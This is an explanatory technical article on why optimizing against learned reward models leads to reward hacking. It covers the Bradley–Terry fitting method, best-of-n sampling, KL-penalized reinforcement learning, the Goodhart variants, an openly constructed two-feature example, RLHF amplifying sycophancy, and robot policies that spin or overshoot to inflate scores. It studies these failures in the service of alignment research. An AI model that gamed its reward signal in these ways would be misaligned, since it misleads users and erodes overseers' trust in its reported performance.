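# Why optimization pressure turns weak reward-model correlations into exploits

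## How a reward model is fitted and then optimized

A reward model is a statistical model that scores an AI system's outputs by estimating how good people would find them. Developers of chat assistants rely on reward models because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but almost anyone can read two answers and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect many such choices, fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. Researchers also use reward models in simulated robotics.

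The procedure works well enough to have become standard, but it fails in a characteristic way. After enough training against the reward model, the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. Part of the score depends on features that were correlated with good answers in the data but didn't make them good.

The *proxy reward* is the reward model's score. The *true reward* is what that score should measure, such as how useful an answer is. Experimenters cannot directly measure the true reward for a real user, so they use a known formula or a larger reward model as a substitute. The *policy* is the system that produces the outputs, and the *reference policy* is the same system before it is optimized against the reward model.

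### From choices to scores

To produce a preference label, an annotator reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response gives only the name Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, notes that political positions change, and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer, which is correct but also longer and more hedged, and the label does not record which of these properties led to the choice. Some labels are also mistaken. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

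To turn choices into scores, developers most often assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73 percent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 percent. Fitting the reward model means searching for the scoring function r that makes the recorded choices jointly most probable. In practice, the developer adjusts r to maximize the sum, over all pairs in the dataset, of the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the response the annotator chose.

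The formula uses only differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score for a given prompt changes nothing, so a raw score of 7 has no meaning by itself. A more important limitation is that the sum includes only the pairs in the dataset. Two scoring functions that agree on every response in the data fit equally well, even if they disagree wildly about a response that no annotator ever compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the inference from comparisons to scores "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data". A reward model still returns a score for a response outside the data, but that score comes from extrapolation.

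What a reward model extrapolates depends on the features it uses. Developers usually build one from a pretrained language model by replacing the final layer with a single numerical output. Just before that output, the network represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, or features (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B, 12,288 in the largest GPT-3), and the score is a weighted sum of them. Liu and colleagues point out that when the features are held fixed, fitting the weights amounts to logistic regression on feature differences. For each pair, developers subtract the rejected response's features from the preferred one's, then find the weights that best predict which responses were preferred.

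The fitted weight does not depend on why a feature runs higher in the preferred responses. Suppose a reward model has length as its only feature, and in every training pair one response is exactly a hundred words longer than the other. If the longer one wins 60 percent of the time, the best fit gives each extra hundred words a weight of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. The weight is the same even if the annotators did not care about length and longer responses won because they more often contained the needed fact. If the reward model also had a perfect measure of whether a response contains that fact, the fit would use that feature instead and give length a weight of zero. With an imperfect measure, length still carries some information about the labels that the other features miss, so it keeps a positive weight.

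Length is then a *spurious feature*, meaning that it predicts the labels in the training data, but raising it does not improve outputs, or does so only within a limited range. Because the score in this toy model is linear, a response a thousand words longer than its rival scores about 4.1 points higher. The formula converts that gap into a 98 percent chance of being preferred, even though no annotator compared such a pair.

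### Picking the best of many samples

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The developer draws n responses to a prompt from the reference policy, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger n means more optimization pressure.

Researchers usually express that pressure as a KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of returned responses has moved from the reference policy's. For each returned response, take the logarithm of its probability under the new procedure divided by its probability under the reference policy, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n the literature uses the formula

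KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Each response has a position u between 0 and 1 in the reference policy's ranking by proxy reward, with 1 the highest. A single draw has density 1 at every u, while the best of n draws has density n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference policy is the average logarithm of the ratio of these densities, taken over the winning draws. That average is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. Since the average of log u for the winner is −1/n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which depends only on n and not on the quality of the reward model.

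The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original policy is about 1.8 nats for n = 16, about 5.9 for n = 1,000, and about 10 for n = 60,000. Increasing the number of samples sixtyfold, from 1,000 to 60,000, therefore adds only about four nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used values of n up to 60,000 in experiments where true reward first rose and then fell.

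The derivation assumes that the n draws are all different. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general the formula is only an upper bound, and that the gap can be arbitrarily large. In their example, the reference policy outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 scores higher. Best-of-n sampling can at most return 1 every time, which puts it log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference policy, but the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing as n increases. The formula is close to exact when repeated samples are unlikely. Beirami and colleagues express this condition as n²δ far below 1, where δ is the highest probability that the reference policy gives to any single output. At n = 1,000, δ must be far below one in a million, which is usually true for paragraph-long answers but never for yes-or-no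 answers.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In each round the current policy answers a batch of prompts and the reward model scores the answers. An algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the network's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The next round starts from the adjusted network. Since the reward model is unreliable far from its data, developers commonly subtract a penalty for drift and maximize

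average proxy reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the reference policy

This objective has an exact solution:

new probability of y = reference probability of y × exp(β × proxy reward of y) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. This is *exponential tilting*. The objective equals a constant minus (1/β) times the KL divergence between the policy and this tilted distribution, so it peaks where the two coincide. At β = 0 the formula returns the reference policy, and as β grows the probability piles up on the highest-scoring outputs. With β = 2, a response that scores three points above another gains a factor of e⁶, about 400, in its odds against that other response. Real training only approximates the solution.

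The notation for β varies between papers. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) multiplies the reward by β in the exponent, as above, while Beirami and colleagues and many others write exp(reward/β), so a large β in their work means weak optimization.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference policy in the formula as a prior and the exponentiated reward as evidence. A spurious feature that adds one point to the proxy reward then counts as much evidence as a real improvement worth one point.

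Reinforcement learning can move further from the reference policy than best-of-n can. Best-of-n only returns responses sampled from the reference policy, and it can make a response at most n times as probable. If a trick that fools the reward model turns up once in a million responses, best-of-1,000 will return it at most once in a thousand. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each round samples from the policy that earlier rounds have already shifted. If each round doubles the trick's frequency, twenty rounds take it from one in a million to nearly always. The policy can also learn a trick that it did not produce at the start. For example, if slightly longer answers score slightly higher, they become common, and later rounds then favor answers that are longer still.

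Gao and colleagues note that best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, whereas each reinforcement learning step modifies the policy left by the previous one, and that without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. They also found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence for the same gain, and concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. In theory, tilting can't produce an output whose reference probability is zero, because it only multiplies that probability. But language models give almost every string some tiny probability, so this limit rarely matters in practice.

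### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it for control. Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, attributes the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Hoskin in 1996. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) splits the law into four mechanisms.

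*Regressional Goodhart* comes from noise. The proxy equals the goal plus some error, so picking the highest proxy value also picks a large error. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone gets players who are better than average but not the best available. Gao and colleagues work out the simplest case, where quality and error are independent and normally distributed. The expected true reward then rises by a fixed share of the rise in proxy reward, equal to the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, expected true reward rises half as much as proxy reward. The share is never negative, so noise of this kind can make optimization disappointing but not harmful.

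*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when selection reaches cases so unusual that the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge that is accurate in ordinary weather may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so storm damage estimates based on its highest readings will be badly wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The fitted relationship may have been too simple all along, in a way that did not matter in the observed range, or the world may work differently beyond that range. *Embedded Agency* compares the step from regressional to extremal Goodhart with the step from interpolation to extrapolation.

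In *causal Goodhart*, someone raises the measure in a way that does not advance the goal, as when a teacher changes a pupil's grades without teaching the pupil anything. For reward models, this typically involves a feature that shares a cause with quality. Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate both this mechanism and the extremal one. If length correlates with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, padding does not improve an answer at any length, and the failure is causal. If extra length does improve answers up to some point beyond the training data and then stops helping, the failure is extremal.

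*Adversarial Goodhart* requires a second party with its own goals. In a story about colonial India that may be only a legend, the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Gao and colleagues judged the models they studied in 2022 too weak to manipulate a reward model this way, so they left the mechanism out of their account.

Noise and extreme cases cause problems even when selecting among existing items, while the causal variant requires an intervention that changes those items. Best-of-n only selects among responses. Reinforcement learning is closer to an intervention because it changes the process that writes them.

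### Tracking true reward and raising it

Good accuracy on held-out comparisons supports the claim that, among ordinary outputs, those with higher proxy reward tend to have higher true reward. It doesn't support the stronger claim that raising the proxy reward will raise the true reward, because the held-out comparisons are also between ordinary outputs.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, also called the reference policy. The proxy must correlate positively with true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. One of the paper's tests is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated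 in normal human driving. When optimized for average speed, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. True reward fell from about −2,280 to about −57,380.

They found the same pattern in a pandemic simulator, a glucose-monitoring simulator, a toy gridworld and a language model. For the language model, true reward, as measured by a larger reward model, dropped from 16.37 to 9.16. All five cases showed the pattern, but earlier work had already singled out the three simulators as examples of reward hacking. The results therefore show that a real correlation can coexist with a collapse in true reward, but not how often this happens.

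Ordinary checks for overfitting do not catch over-optimization. An overfitted model improves on its training examples but gets worse on held-out ones. Lambert stresses that in over-optimization, the proxy reward also improves on held-out prompts but stops tracking what users want. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently low expected error in the reward model guarantees a policy close to the best achievable. It also shows that a reward model with low error on its data can still yield a policy far from the best, mainly because optimization shifts the distribution of outputs.

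How far does a correlation carry, then? Laidlaw and colleagues derived a bound. Measure both gains in standard deviations over the base policy's outputs, and let r be the correlation. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where χ² is a divergence that, compared with KL, penalizes a policy much more heavily for favouring outputs that used to be rare. For best-of-n without repeated samples, χ² works out at (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If the proxy rewards follow a normal distribution and r is 0.5, the right-hand side is positive up to n = 5 and negative from n = 6. At r = 0.9 it stays positive until n is somewhere between 50 and 60. True reward may well keep rising past those points, and if quality and error are both normal it does. The correlation by itself no longer guarantees it.

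## A two-feature reward model worked out by hand

When noise is normally distributed, true reward rises by a fixed share of the rise in proxy reward. A short proof of this rule shows which assumption must fail before optimization can do harm. A reward model with only two features is enough to calculate an example of that failure exactly.

### Noise alone

Let the proxy reward P be the true reward X plus an error Z, with X and Z independent and normal. For any constant k,

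Cov(X − kP, P) = Var(X) − k × (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Setting k = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) makes this covariance zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so X − kP then has the same average among high-scoring outputs as among all outputs. If selection raises the average of P by some amount, the average of X must rise by k times that amount. This is the regressional identity:

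true gain = proxy gain × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

It holds for any procedure that treats outputs with the same proxy reward alike, as best-of-n sampling and exponential tilting do.

Suppose the true reward has variance 1 and the error has variance 4, so that the proxy and true reward have a correlation of only 0.45 and k is one fifth. On average, the best of 16 samples then scores 3.9 points higher than a random sample, and its true reward is 0.8 points higher. For the best of 1,000, the gains are 7.2 and 1.4 points. A developer who treated the score as the true reward would overestimate the improvement by a factor of five, but would still be right to pick the top-scoring output. A developer who knows the two variances can correct the estimate by multiplying it by k, which is why *Embedded Agency* treats regressional Goodhart as the easiest form to beat.

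The result doesn't depend on the error being independent of the true reward. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the ratio to correlated errors, where it becomes

k = (Var(X) + Cov(X, Z)) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2 Cov(X, Z))

Unlike the simple ratio, this can be negative, but only if the covariance is below −Var(X). The proxy then correlates negatively with true reward from the start, which an ordinary accuracy test would detect. So if the variables are jointly normal, a proxy that helps under light selection also helps under heavy selection.

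Majka and El-Mhamdi also point out that as the selection threshold rises, the correlation between proxy and goal *among the selected outputs* falls to zero, even while the expected goal keeps rising without limit. They call this "benign" Goodhart. The selected outputs have similar proxy rewards, so the remaining differences in their quality are mostly unrelated to the score. With an overall correlation of 0.9, for instance, the correlation within the top 1 percent is about 0.54. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) showed that with normal errors the decline is extremely slow. A low correlation among the best-scoring outputs is therefore weak evidence that further selection would do harm.

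### A constructed example

The next reward model is invented for illustration, and its numbers come from no experiment. Each output has two features. Quality, q, is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, with equal chance under the reference policy. The other feature, s, is the amount of detail, measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. It is standard normal and independent of q. The true reward is

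true reward = q + 0.2s − 0.05s²

Somewhat more detail than usual improves the answer. The benefit peaks at s = 2 and falls to zero at s = 4. Beyond that, the extra detail makes the answer worse than one of average length and detail.

Now fit a reward model that can only add up weighted features. By least squares on the reference policy's outputs, the best fit (leaving out a constant) is

proxy reward = q + 0.2s

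This reward model is excellent by the usual tests. It correlates with true reward at about 0.998 and ranks about 99.9 percent of random pairs correctly. Nearly all of its mistakes are on pairs of answers with the same q and values of s that add up to more than 4. The term it lacks, −0.05s², accounts for only half a percent of the variance in true reward. Detail alone is a weak predictor, with a correlation of about 0.2.

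Tilting by β multiplies the probability of each output by exp(βq + 0.2βs), up to a constant. Because this factor splits into a part for q and a part for s, the features stay independent and can be handled separately. Average quality becomes tanh β, which is already 0.96 at β = 2. For detail, the normal density exp(−s²/2) times exp(0.2βs) is proportional to exp(−(s − 0.2β)²/2), which is the same bell curve moved to a mean of 0.2β. That gives

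proxy gain = tanh β + 0.04β

true gain = tanh β + 0.04β − 0.002β²

The KL divergence is the sum of (0.2β)²/2 from detail and a term from quality. The quality term can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, because tilting can at most double the frequency of correct answers.

| β | Mean q | Mean s | KL (nats) | Proxy gain | True gain | Proxy–true correlation under the tilted policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
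| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.7 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 4 | 8.7 | 1.80 | 1.00 | −0.94 |
| 35 | 1.00 | 7 | 25 | 2.40 | −0.05 | −0.99 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 10 | 51 | 3.00 | −2.00 | −1.00 |

Up to β = 2 the proxy is about as good as the true reward itself. True reward peaks at β = 10, falls back to the reference policy's level near β = 34.5, and then keeps falling. At β = 50 every answer is correct, yet the average answer is two points worse than the average under the reference policy, where half of the answers are wrong. (Once quality is at its ceiling, the true gain is a parabola in the mean of s, and so close to the kind of curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to their best-of-n results.)

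The correlation in the last column passes through zero where true reward peaks and then approaches −1, whereas in the benign case above it only fades. By β = 20, a higher proxy reward nearly always means a worse answer. The reference data contains no sign of this reversal. The regression slope of true reward on proxy reward there is exactly 1, so the regressional calculation predicts a true gain of 2.4 at β = 35, but the actual gain is slightly below zero.

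Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee, which combines the correlation with the χ² divergence, does better. At β = 10 it guarantees a true gain of at least 0.67, compared with an actual gain of 1.2. It stops guaranteeing any gain at about β = 11.5, shortly after the peak and long before the gain is lost. The close match with the peak is a coincidence of these numbers, since the bound does not depend on the curve in s. But the bound does correctly show that a correlation of 0.998 is reliable for only a few nats of optimization.

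Only reinforcement learning can realistically reach the harmful region. Best-of-n sampling would need about 2 × 10¹¹ samples per prompt to get to 25 nats. With 60,000 samples, the largest number that Gao and colleagues used, the winning answer has an s of about 4.1 and the true gain is still about 1.0. Under the reference policy, roughly one output in 800 billion has an s of 7 or more, so no annotator would have compared such an answer.

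### Why the gain moves to the weak feature

One rule accounts for the whole table. Let g be any property of an output and write E_β for the average under the policy tilted by β. Differentiating the formula for the tilted average gives

rate of change of E_β[g] = E_β[g × P] − E_β[g] × E_β[P] = Cov_β(g, P)

As β increases, the average of a property g changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy reward P under the *current* policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the total shift from the reference policy over a whole step equals the covariance of g with exp(β × P) under the reference policy, divided by the normalizing constant Z. For small β, this is approximately β × Cov(g, P). They prove a parallel result for best-of-n, in which the output's rank raised to the power n − 1 replaces the exponential. Tilting an already tilted policy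 a little further is the same as tilting the reference policy by a slightly larger β, so the small-β approximation applies at every stage.

The covariance of q with the proxy is the variance of q, which is 1 − tanh²β. It starts at 1 and falls toward 0 as correct answers replace incorrect ones, because a property that every output shares can't covary with anything. The covariance of s with the proxy is 0.2 at every β, because tilting shifts the bell curve of s without narrowing it. Each feature's contribution to the rise in proxy reward is its covariance times its weight, which is 1 − tanh²β for quality and a constant 0.04 for detail. Quality accounts for 96 percent of the rise at the start, half of it at β = 2.3, and less than half a percent at β = 5, after which nearly all of the rise comes from detail.

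Reducing the feature's weight protects the policy at a fixed β, but not if training runs to a fixed KL divergence. Suppose detail helped ten times less, so that the true reward were q + 0.02s − 0.05s² and the fitted weight 0.02. The correlation of s with true reward would drop to 0.02, low enough that most people would ignore it. At a fixed β, s would move ten times more slowly. But with a fixed budget of 25 nats, improving quality uses only 0.69, and the remaining 24.3 move s to about 7 whatever its weight is. True reward would then end 1.3 points below its starting level, which is worse than in the original example because detail provides less benefit to offset the harm. Best-of-n depends only on the ranking, so any positive weight on s also puts the most detailed of the correct answers on top.

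Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of the drift on language models, using sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, as the property. They took a set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored all of them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. They then ran best-of-n sampling with a different language model. Sycophancy rose with n on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as the covariance rule requires. The experiment checks only the direction of the shift, not its size.

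The direction of the drift can also reverse as optimization pressure grows. Suppose answers with some property usually score one point below answers without it, but one in a thousand scores ten points above. The property lowers the score on average, so weak tilting makes it rarer. Beyond β of about 0.6, the rare high scorers dominate the exponential average, and the property becomes more common than it was under the reference policy. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample of this type. A covariance measured on reference outputs therefore predicts only the initial drift.

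### Unbounded quality

Now suppose q is standard normal instead of +1 or −1, so there is no limit to how good an answer can be, and everything else stays the same. The best linear fit is still q + 0.2s. Since q has variance 1 in both versions, the correlation between proxy and true reward is still 0.998.

Tilting now moves the mean of q to β and the mean of s to 0.2β, with a KL divergence of 0.52β² nats. A limit of 25 nats allows β of about 6.9, so average quality reaches 6.9 and average detail reaches 1.4. The proxy gain is 7.2 and the true gain is 7.1. Because quality keeps its variance, it still accounts for 96 percent of both the rise in proxy reward and the KL divergence. True reward would not peak until β = 260, at about 35,000 nats.

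Correlation doesn't distinguish the two versions, and pairwise accuracy is misleading because it is higher in the version where optimization exploits the reward model. The reward model orders about 98.3 percent of random pairs correctly in the harmless version and 99.9 percent in the harmful one. In the harmless version, quality is continuous, so many pairs are nearly tied, and the reward model's slightly wrong treatment of detail decides their order. In the harmful version, a correct answer and an incorrect one are two points apart, a gap the reward model almost never misjudges.

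### What a weak correlation needs to become an exploit

The example fails because quality saturates, the spurious feature can still change, and that feature's benefit runs out. Removing any one of these three conditions prevents the failure.

The difference between the two versions above is saturation, which depends on both the task and the policy. A short factual question has a best possible answer, and a policy that already gives it every time can raise its score only in other ways. On a hard proof, the policy may have room to improve for a long time.

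The feature must also have room to increase. If s could only be +1 or −1, the fitted weight would still be 0.2, but tilting could at most make every answer correct and every s equal to +1, so the true gain would level off at 1.2. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about sycophancy. For a yes-or-no property, the shift is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the property's frequency under the reference policy, so a policy that almost never agrees with false claims will hardly drift under tilting. A ceiling on the feature, a small sample budget and an early stop all work by limiting how far the feature can move.

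Finally, the benefit of detail has to end or reverse within the range that optimization can reach. If detail helped equally at every level, the proxy would be exactly right. Suppose each unit of detail is worth 0.2 up to s = 2 and nothing after that. The fitted weight is almost the same, at 0.195, but the true gain stays near 1.4 while the proxy gain climbs to 2.9 at β = 50. The extra detail is still an exploit because it raises the score without improving quality, but it only wastes effort. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar plateau in a model without such a feature. When the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed, the expected goal rises with selection, then levels off and never falls. Saturation alone therefore explains why true quality stops improving, but a decline requires something more, such as a reversal like the one in s or errors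 with heavier tails.

A reward model that included s² as a feature would recover the true reward exactly. The reference data contain enough information to fit it, since about 2 percent of outputs lie beyond the point where more detail hurts. The failure in this example is therefore a modeling mistake, the kind of extremal Goodhart where the fitted relationship was too simple all along. But adding s² works because the true curve is a parabola everywhere. If the curve followed the parabola only within the range of the data and bent differently outside it, the richer model would fit the data just as well and fail further out.

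*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general account of saturation. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the achievable combinations of these frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and any reward function is a direction in that space. Moving in the proxy's direction from a point inside the solid raises true reward as long as the proxy and true reward directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow the face in a direction that still raises the proxy, and this may lower true reward. In the two-feature example, the corresponding face is the limit at which every answer is correct.

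To see how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small environments, including grid mazes, trees and random transition tables with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and mixed in increasing amounts of the other to create proxies. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. That percentage doesn't estimate the risk for a language model, because it depends on how they drew the environments and rewards, and none of the proxies came from preference labels. But true reward can fall even when nothing was designed to make it fall, though in most experiments it did not follow this pattern.

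They also proved that a developer who knows an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and true rewards can stop optimizing early enough to keep the true reward from falling. This stopping rule prevented every fall in their tests, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it has to allow for the worst true reward compatible with that limit.

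### When features compete for a limited resource

In the constructed example, detail and correctness don't trade off against each other, but often they would. When an answer's length is fixed, using more words for one thing leaves fewer for another. Optimization can then do harm even if more of any feature in the proxy, with the others held fixed, would always improve the answer.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes this case. A person cares about L attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but the proxy includes only some of them. A constraint limits how much of the attributes there can be at once. In the paper's example, a system recommends content online, and the designer's utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four can add up to at most 100, which represents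 users' finite attention. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality because they are the easiest to measure.

In this illustration, revenue and engagement start at 1, and diversity and well-being start at 7. The squares of the four values add up to 100, and utility, their sum, is 16. At this point, an extra unit of revenue lowers diversity by only about a seventh of a unit. As the optimizer increases the proxy, utility rises until all four attributes are 5 and utility reaches its maximum of 20. Revenue and diversity now trade off one for one. The proxy can still increase, but each further unit of revenue lowers diversity by more than a unit. When revenue and engagement reach 7, diversity falls seven times as fast as revenue rises. The proxy peaks when revenue and engagement are both about 7.07 and the other two attributes are zero. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

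The loss here comes entirely from what the proxy leaves out. No feature is spurious in the way detail was in the earlier example, and a unit of revenue is worth as much to the designer at 7 as at 1. The covariance rule explains the loss. Once the budget is fully used, outputs with more of the measured attributes tend to have less of the unmeasured ones, so pushing up the proxy drives the unmeasured ones down. Gao and colleagues see a resemblance to the extremal failures in their own experiments, where a reward model may not depend on features that matter.

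Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization settles at some final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. That value may be tolerable. In the recommendation example, the loss stops at 14.1 because the budget is a sum of squares, so negative values also use it up and the optimizer gains nothing by pushing diversity below zero. Their main theorem covers constraints under which lowering an attribute always frees resources for the others, and it gives the exact condition for unlimited loss. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable. If that holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any fixed incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any level. When the condition holds, the reason is typically diminishing returns, since the attributes in the proxy become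 worth less per unit of resource as they grow.

The result applies to unlimited optimization and doesn't establish how much optimizing the proxy helps before it starts to do harm. In the arithmetic above, a developer who stopped at 5 would have reached the optimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that either of two changes to the setup restores guaranteed gains. First, the optimizer can hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any increase in a suitable proxy also increases utility. Alternatively, the person can keep replacing the proxy, each time choosing the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource, provided that the optimizer wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the person to react. Both remedies require knowledge that the incomplete proxy was meant to make unnecessary, since either the optimizer has to recognize attributes that nobody listed or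 the person has to know at each step which attributes matter most.

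## Simulated robots that spin and overshoot

A reward model for a chat assistant computes its score from thousands of unlabelled numbers, so it is hard to tell which of them an exploit uses. In a simulated robot task, the inputs are a few dozen named quantities, such as joint angles and distances, and the true reward is a known formula. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) used such tasks to trace exploits from a pattern in the preference data to the resulting behaviour.

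### Accurate reward models, poor policies

The researchers studied three main tasks. In Reacher, an arm with two joints must bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it must scratch a spot on a person's arm. For each task, they trained an expert policy on the true reward and recorded it while replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. This gave 324 attempts of very mixed quality. They paired each attempt with every other one, which produced 52,326 comparisons, and used the true reward to determine which attempt won.

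Tien and colleagues then fitted a small neural network to these comparisons and trained a policy on the network's score for one million steps. They trained a second policy on the true reward for the same number of steps. The results are averages over three random seeds.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Policy trained on | Proxy reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
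| Reacher | 96.6% | reward model | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| | | true reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | reward model | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| | | true reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | reward model | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| | | true reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

In every task, the policy trained on the reward model earned a higher proxy reward than the policy that performed the task well, so reinforcement learning did optimize the proxy. The reward models were also about as accurate on new pairs as on their training pairs, so overfitting doesn't explain the poor behaviour either. Tien and colleagues call this combination of low test error and poor behaviour after optimization *reward misidentification*.

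More data helped only in Feeding, where success rose from 6 percent with 780 comparisons to 60 percent with 52,326. Success in Itch Scratching never exceeded about 1 percent. In Reacher, the true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7 as the dataset grew, even though held-out accuracy improved. The exception was a fifth task, HalfCheetah, in which a simulated animal has to run. With the two larger datasets, its reward model scored the expert policy at least about as high as the policy trained on the reward model. The true reward in HalfCheetah depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the reward model's inputs. More speed is always better, so optimizing it does no harm, as in the version of the two-feature example where quality has no ceiling.

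### From a slight correlation to fast spinning

The true reward in Reacher is minus the distance from the arm's tip to the target, minus a penalty for using force. Joint speed isn't part of the formula, but in the training data, fast-moving states had a slightly higher reward than slow ones, and the fitted score rose slightly with the speed of each joint.

Tien and colleagues examined the learned reward with saliency maps, which plot how much the score changes for a small change in each input at each moment. They also plotted how widely each input varied during an attempt. The score was only slightly sensitive to joint speed, but the optimized policy made the arm fold up and spin, which varied the speed so widely that the small effect added up to a large reward.

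The reward model gives a low score to an arm that merely folds, correctly ranking it below one that reaches the target. But spinning adds more to the score than missing the target takes away. Distance to the target can't fall below zero, which limits the reward for reaching it, whereas joint speed has much more room to grow. The constructed example had the same imbalance, but its answers stayed correct as they became more detailed. In Reacher, an arm that spins fast can't hold its tip at the target, so the exploit also stops it from doing the task.

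Removing irrelevant inputs from the reward model fixes most of this. When Tien and colleagues removed the joint angles, joint speeds and target coordinates, which they call distractor features, performance improved drastically. In Reacher, performance worsened almost in proportion to the number of distractors left in.

### A relevant feature with the wrong shape

The Feeding exploit is harder to remove. The true reward falls as the distance between spoon and mouth grows, but the reward model's inputs include the signed difference in position along each axis. Let x be the spoon's position on the front-to-back axis, with x = 0 at the mouth and negative values in front of it. Ignoring the other axes, the correct contribution to the reward is −|x|. While the spoon is in front of the mouth, −|x| equals x, so a reward model that adds x makes no error. Behind the mouth, at x = 0.3, the correct contribution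 is −0.3, but this model adds 0.3.

Most recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, so the data contained far more low-reward states in front of the face than behind the head. The saliency map showed that the learned reward had a nearly constant slope along this front-to-back axis, whereas a correct reward would rise as the spoon neared the mouth and fall once it went past. The optimized policy moved the spoon toward the face and sometimes behind the head.

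The true reward depends on position relative to the mouth, so a developer removing irrelevant inputs would keep that feature, and removing distractors did not improve Feeding. The network fitted the wrong shape to the relationship between position and reward, which makes this a real counterpart of the missing s² term. Here, though, the network could have represented the correct shape, but the data provided little signal for learning it.

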